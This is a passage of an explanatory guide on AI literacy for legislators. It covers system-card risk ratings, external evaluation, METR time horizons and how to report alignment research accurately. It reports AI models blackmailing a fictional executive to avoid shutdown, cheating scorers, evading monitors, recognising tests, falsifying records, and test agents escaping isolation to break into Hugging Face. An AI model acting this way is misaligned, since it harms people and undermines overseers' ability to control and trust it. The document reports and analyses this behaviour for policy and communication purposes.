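Some developers publish their models' weights, which they cannot recall afterwards. Anyone can copy the files, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, often with a modest amount of further training. If Congress answered Timmons by requiring companies to block requests for pornographic images of real people, the rule could work for services that companies run on their own machines. It would do little about an image model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the law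 would also have to cover the people who make and share the images. A power to order the withdrawal of a dangerous model would likewise do little about downloaded copies. Publishing weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can study the model and a government office with Walkinshaw's worry about sensitive data can run it without sending anything to a company. Legislators may decide for or against restricting publication, but any restriction has to apply before release.

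Finally, developers largely report on themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside testing helps, but "external evaluation" covers many arrangements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. A bill that counts external evaluation as compliance should specify who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, and whether the developer can stop publication.

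A policymaker doesn't need most of what a technical introduction to AI covers. Her decisions don't depend on the mathematics of training or the internal design of the network, and she doesn't need to memorise benchmark rankings, which may change before her committee next meets. However, someone drafting a law that applies to models above a certain amount of training computation needs to know how developers count that computation and how well it predicts capability. A staff member can provide those details for the particular bill.

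### What published frameworks leave out

In *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), the best-known academic account of the subject, Duri Long and Brian Magerko drew 17 competencies from earlier research and grouped them under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. Several are useful to a legislator, including distinguishing general from narrow AI, knowing that computers often learn from data, and recognising that people choose and adjust the models.

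Another of the 17 competencies is "programmability", the understanding that agents are programmable. This is a sound lesson for a student building a small robot, but a legislator could easily take it as support for the belief that AI "will only do as programmed". Long and Magerko wrote before chatbots had a mass audience, when much of AI education involved that kind of student project. Their list does not include distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do, or judging a safety test.

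The OECD and the European Commission published a draft framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. Its 22 competences cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One of the skills is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. A legislator reading a system card can't do this, because she has only a company's statement about thousands of outputs she will never see. The draft also doesn't cover evaluation awareness or the release of weights. That is reasonable for a school curriculum, but it would be a serious gap if a parliament used the framework for its members.

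Training for officials comes closer, at least in the topics it lists. The AI Training Act, a 2022 American law, requires a programme for federal staff involved in buying technology. It must cover how AI works, its benefits to government, its risks (such as discrimination and privacy), ways to reduce those risks and future trends. An instructor could teach all seven facts under these headings, but could also comply with the law by covering only neural networks, biased data and privacy. A purchasing officer who took the narrower course might spot a biased hiring tool but still accept a test of the underlying model as evidence about the product she is buying.

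### Measuring literacy

The easiest way to check whether such training works is to ask officials how well they understand AI. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 13 scales that rely on self-ratings and only three that test performance.

Self-ratings are a poor measure because people can mistake familiarity for understanding. In a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, wrote explanations of how the devices worked, and then rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower because writing the explanations had exposed gaps. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day may likewise give herself a high score without knowing that it was trained. Good teaching can also lower self-ratings while it raises knowledge, since students learn of topics they didn't know existed,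 such as evaluation awareness. Officials whose superiors will see the results also have a reason to rate themselves highly.

An objective test asks questions that have right and wrong answers. Marie Hornberger and two colleagues published one for university students in 2023, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They built it on Long and Magerko's competencies, so a high score shows little about alignment. A test for policymakers could apply the seven facts to short cases:

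- A company publishes a model's weights and learns a month later that the model gives dangerous instructions. Can the company withdraw every copy?
- An outside laboratory finds that a model can carry out a complex cyberattack. What does this show about whether the model would do so unprompted?
- Two products run on the same weights, but only one refuses a certain request. What could explain the difference?
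- A new model shows fewer faults than its predecessor in simulated tests. Give two possible reasons.

The answers to the first two are "no" and "very little". For the third, a good answer would mention filters or different instructions. The fourth is the hardest, because a full answer needs two possible explanations: that the model behaves better, and that it is better at recognising tests. Even a perfect score would not guarantee that a legislator remembers any of this when she meets a company's representative. A more realistic test would be to give her a page from a system card and ask what she would want to know before relying on it.

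### Reading one claim: misalignment risk is "low"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", and it refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons. Suppose the legislator with the testing bill reads this assessment, and a colleague argues that it makes the bill unnecessary.

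She should begin with what the sentence covers. Anthropic is rating the risk of catastrophe, so a model could often mislead its users in small ways and still receive a "low". The rating also leaves out deliberate misuse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models compared. That result is compatible with the "low" rating, because doing what a criminal asks is a different problem from pursuing something nobody asked for.

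The word "remains" also matters. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, as posing "very low" alignment risk. The August report raised the rating to "low", and the September card kept it there. A reader who starts with the September card could easily miss that Anthropic had recently rated the risk lower.

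The legislator may ask which tests produced the rating. It comes from an argument that uses tests as part of its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims in its table of contents, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without being noticed), that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm, and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report came out in August and its argument concerned earlier models, so the legislator should ask what Anthropic changed for Opus 5.5.

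The card for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, shows what such an update looks like. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden task while a second model, the monitor, tries to catch it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22% of attempts in one setting and 13.9% in another, while an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic also called its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less. It judged that neither point significantly weakened the argument and kept the rating at "low". That may well be right, but a legislator who sees only the rating cannot tell that it involved a judgment call.

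The main new evidence about Opus 5.5's behaviour is an automated audit, which *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) says covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model the company has tested. Help Net Security adds that in another evaluation the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The legislator should ask how often the older models did so, since a common fault could still occur often after an 85% drop.

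Policymakers need to know that the audit's scenarios are simulated. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, which should make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Even so, the share of audit transcripts in which recognition of a test seemed to affect the model's choices rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5, while the audit results improved. These figures don't show that one change caused the other, but a legislator could ask to see the audit results for transcripts with and without signs of evaluation awareness, side by side. In the Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

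Anthropic gave its own model the rating. The audit is automated, and an AI model scores the transcripts for evaluation awareness. The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which might catch errors but doesn't replace a reviewer outside the company. A legislator could ask for a sample of transcripts that human experts have graded independently, and how often they disagreed with the AI model's scores.

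The announcement names METR and a second organisation, Frontier Design, as external evaluators, and its next sentence is about alignment, so a hurried reader could conclude that METR had checked the alignment results. METR's (2026) summary of the Opus 5.5 test describes an unpaid, preliminary evaluation of how the model might speed up AI research, for which METR had ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. METR states that the summary does not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The system card is more precise than the announcement on this point, since it mentions external testing only in connection with AI research. The legislator would still need to find out what Frontier Design tested.

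Outsiders did examine the argument behind the rating, but their review appeared four weeks after the card. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They began before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Access varies between reviews. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report and other material. So the legislator should ask what the reviewers could see and whether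 they ran any tests of their own.

**What result would change the rating?** Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This was a cautious decision, and it shows that the rating depends on judgement as well as test results. Before the next release, the legislator could ask Anthropic to name a test result or type of incident that would raise the rating again, and to say what the company would then do differently.

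She might also ask how confident Anthropic is in the argument as a whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They took a small piece of one about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to almost 5%. Similarly, someone 95% sure of each of eight independent claims would be only about 66% sure that all eight were true. A long list of individually convincing claims can therefore support a conclusion less firmly than it seems to. But some of Anthropic's claims rest on several lines of evidence, any of which might be enough, and Barrett and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for arguments of that kind. Having 34%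 doubt about an argument also wouldn't mean a 34% chance of catastrophe, since the conclusion can be true even if part of the case for it fails.

The legislator can now tell her colleague that Anthropic has published a detailed argument, including its weak points, and that the rating is some evidence against an immediate danger from this model. The rating is not a reason to drop a bill on testing, because only a developer or a tester with deep access could answer many of her remaining questions.

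### Literacy for everyone or experts on staff

The Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to the blogger who summarised it. No legislature will get all its members to read that much, so somebody has to decide what legislators should know themselves and what they should leave to specialists.

One argument for broad AI literacy among policymakers is the number of decisions that involve AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 bills on AI introduced across 48 American states in 2026, and describes AI as part of almost every policy debate. A health committee considering a diagnostic tool may never think to consult an alignment specialist. According to Transformer, training programmes aim to teach policymakers what to ask, whose answers to doubt and how to recognise when a neutral-sounding claim is political. Without such training, policymakers rely on briefings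 by companies. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, on all subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The law professor Spencer Overton also made a democratic argument at the April roundtable, telling lawmakers that constituents look to the person they voted for, not to companies, to protect them.

One argument for expert staff is that legislators are generalists by design. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that representatives come from different backgrounds and are rarely at the leading edge of science. He wants someone on hand who can help them understand "what they're not being told". Finding out that METR's test of Opus 5.5 did not cover alignment, for example, takes hours of reading several documents. Specialist knowledge also goes out of date, and it is easier to keep a few advisers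 current than several hundred members. A little training might even do harm if it makes a member confident enough to ignore her advisers.

Relying on experts also has problems. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a legislature can't match their salaries. An adviser hired from a developer may unintentionally share its assumptions, and a member who knows nothing about the subject has no way to notice. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with only the direction that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Better advisers would not fix that, because someone still has to decide what the policy should achieve.

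The two cases mostly concern different knowledge. The seven facts are few enough for every member who votes on AI to learn, and they change slowly. Published weights, for example, will be as hard to recall in five years as they are now. The details of a particular system card may matter for only a few months and are better left to staff, or to a technology assessment office where a legislature has one. The member can't delegate the decision about how much risk to accept, or the judgement of whether her adviser has answered her question.

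## Turning a research finding into an accurate claim

The legislator had to read several documents to learn what Anthropic meant by "low". Most readers won't do that, so whoever writes the one sentence they see has to do the reading for them. The safest way to write that sentence is to draft a much longer one first.

### Write the long version first

A complete claim answers six questions. METR's 2025 test of o3, in which the model tricked the scoring software instead of speeding up a program, gives an answer to each:

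1. What did the researchers do? They asked a model to make a small program run faster, then checked how it had earned its score.
2. To which system? OpenAI's o3.
3. Under what conditions? The model could see the scoring code.
4. How often did the result occur? In every run of that task.
5. Compared with what? With 0.7% of runs across another collection of tasks.
6. What does the result not show? How often o3 cheats for ordinary users, or whether later models cheat.

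Real-world AI incidents require extra questions because no researcher set the conditions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident.

The writer doesn't have to publish the long version, but she can use it to see what each cut removes. To decide whether to keep a condition, she can ask whether a reader who knew it would make a different decision from one who didn't. A legislator who hears that o3 cheated in every run may expect the same in any product, so she needs to know that the task was unusual and the scoring code was visible. She doesn't need the name of the graphics software, because it wouldn't affect her decisions.

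The same check catches understatement. "o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs" is accurate, but it would be less reassuring to someone who knew that o3 cheated every time on one task, or that METR warned its counts might be too low.

Some conditions take almost no space to state. "o3 cheated" is as short as "AI cheats", and from it the reader learns that one model did something in the past.

### Where distortion enters

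Sumner and colleagues found that much of the exaggeration in the British health news they studied was already in the universities' press releases. Because their study was observational, it could not show that better releases would lead to better news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine press offices. For some releases they proposed wording that matched the strength of the evidence, and for some an explicit caveat about cause and effect.

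When a press release had a headline that matched the evidence, 60% of the resulting news headlines did too, compared with 32% for other releases. However, press officers could reject the more careful headlines and claims that the team proposed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the team compared the groups as originally assigned, the figures were much closer, at 56% and 52%. The result for coverage was clearer, with 55% of releases making the news whether or not the team had proposed changes, which is relevant to press officers who may fear that careful wording will put journalists off.

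Many readers now get their summaries from a language model instead of a press office. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it turned a result about the people studied into a statement about people in general, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into advice. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did this in 26 to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

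Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the texts came from general science and medicine, so the percentages may not apply to current models summarising alignment papers. An editor can still easily look for these errors by comparing the subject and tense of each sentence in a machine summary with the original. Changing "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed" to "AI models blackmail", for example, adds a claim that nobody tested.

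### Blackmail in a fictional company

That example comes from a widely reported alignment experiment. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail an engineer. In June it published a fuller report on 16 models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email and, in the main version, had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Nobody told the model to use blackmail, but the emails showed that an executive planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and was having an affair.

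Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models resorted to blackmail much less often. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, and it blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs of a version that Anthropic adapted for it.

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. In another variation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

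Anthropic acknowledged the experiment's limits in the report. It had deliberately left the models few options other than failing at their goal or causing harm. It had also placed the information about the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which may have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Most of this did not fit in a headline. In May, TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". A reader could easily conclude that a working system had threatened engineers who tried to take it offline. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", had the same problem. In June, VentureBeat wrote that leading models "show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives", which gave the highest rate and left out that the executive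 was fictional. The opening of TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) did better, because it mentioned stress tests in simulated corporate environments.

Anthropic's own wording made the mistake easy. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a post named after the June report, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage from the May system card that attracted the media attention. It reads in part, "In these scenarios, Claude Opus 4 will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". Dropping "In these scenarios" turns the sentence into a prediction about a product.

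A version in 25 words could be:

> In a 2025 simulation that Anthropic designed to leave AI models few options, several leading models usually blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them.

This drops the individual rates and the comparison, but keeps the simulation and its narrow design, because a reader without them would expect blackmail in an ordinary office. With 100 words there is room for more:

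In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 AI models in a fictional company. Each model ran an email account and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Nobody told the models to use blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs, while some models rarely did. When there was neither a planned replacement nor a conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared. Anthropic built the scenario to leave few options and knew of no such case in real use. It says its models since late 2025 no longer use blackmail in this test.

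The last sentence refers to *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this evaluation. Someone who still writes that "Claude blackmails people" is therefore describing models that Anthropic has replaced. But the perfect score covers only one developer's models on one test. Anthropic cautioned that training on situations close to a test can suppress bad behaviour there without carrying over well to other situations. The scenario is also well known by now, so a newer model may recognise it.

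Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only role-playing. Calling the behavior "just role-play" would therefore understate the finding.

### What a time horizon measures

Headlines about the blackmail experiment left out its conditions. With METR's time horizon, the more common mistake is misreading the unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes.

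METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the times of their successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's probability of success as 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b log t))), where a and b are the fitted constants. The horizon is the value of t at which this probability is 50%, which occurs when a = b log t.

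The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. An executive can't infer from this estimate that she can leave an agent working unsupervised from evening until morning. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so the model may finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time, or fail at it.

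The finance director with the invoices would go wrong in other ways too. The model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and METR (2026) notes that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Her agent may also have to read forms on a screen. In a follow-up study, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, 12 hours would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so they are closer to a job for a new freelancer than to the work of someone who already knows the company's suppliers.

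A model that succeeds "half the time" may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would get no use from it.

The number is rough even as a measure of difficulty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and it estimated the human time for many of them without watching anyone do the work. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart,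 it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was "more than 270 hours" when it counted cheating as success. A writer should not turn that figure into weeks of human work, but can say that the result was beyond what METR could measure well.

Comparisons between models' time horizons can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Retellings can also omit when an estimate was made. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells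 an MIT Technology Review article, states that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original long-run estimate was six to seven months.

These warnings could suggest to a reader that the trend is an illusion, and Ramez Naam comes close to that view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. His evidence includes data from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that no model in METR's original study exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer.

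Test tasks are tidier than real work, so a claim about a time horizon should say "self-contained software tasks". But OpenAI's figures were 23% and 13% in March, so success at the longer tasks nearly tripled by October. Quoting only the latest figure would hide that increase. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks a model had reached half of that, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

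Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that the improvement is rapid and that it is becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, in one of these tasks models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

A fair short version of the March result is "METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 12 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours." An even shorter version should still include "half the time" and "take a person."

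### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents attack software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many people know the story as "AI escaped".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI had not given the agents the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited the store to send requests to the internet. They then ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning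 shot" and attributed most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

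OpenAI wrote that one of the main reasons for the attack was that the agents wanted to cheat by looking up solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. OpenAI's account supports part of this, since it describes agents that kept attacking days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents feared, so the break-in didn't help them.

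METR was right to write "seemed", because it inferred the motive from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, mentions that some attackers gave other reasons, such as getting solutions to specific tasks or obtaining shared credentials.

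"AI escaped" is true in the sense that the agents got out of the isolation OpenAI had set up. But the phrase also suggests a system that wanted freedom and is now loose, when these agents were trying to pass a test, and it leaves out OpenAI. Timnit Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product, and that the incident was fundamentally a security failure. OpenAI's own account lends this some support. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings. But a security failure doesn't explain everything,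 because nobody had directed the agents to attack another company.

Some early coverage was too reassuring. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote, "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The article drew on Hugging Face's report and on a remark by Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the report, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the reasoning that OpenAI published in August shows that at least one agent noted the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal. METR also found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

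The agents' attempts to tamper with their own records are just as easy to understate or exaggerate. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, so it would be wrong to write that the agents hid nothing. But Greenblatt describes the falsifications as small tests that were easy to notice, and says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The legislator's bill would require developers to test models before release, and she needs more detail than "AI escaped" to judge whether it would have prevented the incident. A usable sentence would be, "In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got around its controls and broke into another company, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test." Her bill might not have prevented this break-in, because it happened during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

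She would also need to know the date of whatever she reads, because the reported account changed over the summer. Hugging Face first reported an attack by an unknown AI model. On 21 July OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By late August the investigators' evidence suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR's figures cover 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI traces the first message board to May and the attacks on its own systems to 19 July. An article that accurately reported the July statements could still mislead readers about which model was mainly responsible.

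Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are a failure of public reporting only if they are made silently. A dated correction, he says, preserves what each organisation knew at the time and why its account changed. Anyone who has briefed a committee on the July version can likewise send the members a note with the old claim, the new one and the date.

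## Choosing terms and analogies

A sentence about an experiment can state every condition and still mislead a reader who understands one of its words differently from the writer. "Alignment" is especially likely to cause this problem because researchers themselves use it to mean different things.

### What "alignment" refers to

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort uses of the word "alignment" by asking what researchers want to align and with what. They find three main answers.

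The first is task reliability, which means that a system does what its developers or users want. A chatbot that invents a court case is misaligned in this sense because it has done its job badly. The second, social judiciousness, concerns what happens when people use a system in a real setting. A video site's recommendation system may get more clicks, as its designers wanted, and still be misaligned because it makes its users more polarised. The third, takeover avoidance, mostly concerns future systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system is misaligned if its goals are bad for people, and researchers worry that it would hide those goals until nobody could stop it. The term "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on takeover avoidance.

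Suppose the legislator's testing bill contains this clause: "Before release, an independent auditor shall confirm that the model is aligned with human intent." One buyer will be a city housing office, which wants the model to rank applications.

An auditor checking task reliability would give the model several hundred old applications and count how often it applied the office's rules correctly. An auditor checking social judiciousness would have to visit the office to find out whether disabled applicants wait longer once staff start following the ranking. An auditor looking for signs of a future takeover would have little interest in housing. She would give the model a long task on a simulated network, leave a password where the model could find it, and watch whether the model used it without permission.

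The model could pass the first audit and fail the second because the office's rules were unfair, or pass both and fail the third. Under the clause as written, a developer could choose the cheapest of the three audits and announce that its model was aligned.

The clause echoes the EU's AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent". Jha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't distinguish between these kinds of audit either. The phrase alone describes task reliability, but its context is closer to takeover avoidance. It follows the words "issues of control" in an introductory passage about the risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

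The legislator can avoid the problem by leaving the word out. Her clause could require evidence that the model performs its advertised tasks at a stated error rate, that it treated protected groups no worse than others in a trial in the setting where it will be used, and that it did not take access it didn't need or hide its actions in simulated tests. In a speech, she could call these "doing its job", "treating people fairly" and "staying under human control".

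Jha and colleagues also argue that the three aims can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it is also more competent, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad. They consider the reply that the aims mostly agree in practice. For example, filtering training data may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of the abilities that task reliability depends on. They accept this example but doubt that it is typical. However, they have little measured evidence of conflict, and they list as an open question how often work against false statements increases the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers. An explainer can confidently say that the three aims need different tests, but should present the conflict between them as an argument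 rather than a measured result.

"AI safety" is similarly ambiguous. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the term should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. It also finds that people in the field often use the term only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. A mayor who is worried about police cameras and invites a speaker on "AI safety" may therefore get a talk about human extinction.

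### "Wants", "deceives" and "schemes"

Alignment researchers regularly describe models with words for human mental states, and other researchers have objected to such language for decades. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested that these programmers use the name "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part understood something.

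Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender took up McDermott's point in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a 2026 article in the journal First Monday. They identify eight categories of human-like description and advise writers on how to avoid them, according to *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's overview of recent research. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Inie and Bender argue that such language oversells the systems, encourages people to trust them too much, and lets developers avoid responsibility for harmful output. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), who work for the American privacy group EPIC, add in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that it helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

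A different complaint, about evidence, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on whether AI systems scheme, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals, and had no strong theory to test. In 1979 one of them, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of its signing imitated its teachers or responded to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues recommend making research on scheming more rigorous rather than stopping it.

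Defenders of mental-state words reply that these can describe what a system does without implying that it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that saying a system has agency does not by itself imply that it has experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that crediting something with beliefs and goals makes sense when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" will predict a chess program's next move better than she could by reading its code. "Agency" mostly has this behavioural sense in arguments about catastrophic risk too. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account of those arguments, it means roughly an ability to take sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision.

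The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this reply. If the agents had only been trying to find the flag, they should have stopped once they had it. METR's conclusion that they were trying to satisfy the scorer explains why they continued. "They wanted to be free" doesn't explain why they were so interested in the scorer. So some descriptions in terms of goals are better than others, and evidence can help us choose between them. However, METR chose its description after the event, and fitting what has already happened is weaker evidence for a description than predicting what happens next.

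Some words require more evidence than others. "Tried to" requires little more than a series of actions that lead towards a result. "Deceived" requires a sign that the system had the correct information and stated something else. "Schemed" requires evidence of concealment, a plan, and a goal that nobody gave the system, so a single surprising transcript is rarely enough. When there isn't enough evidence for a word, or when readers may think it implies feelings, the writer can describe the behaviour instead.

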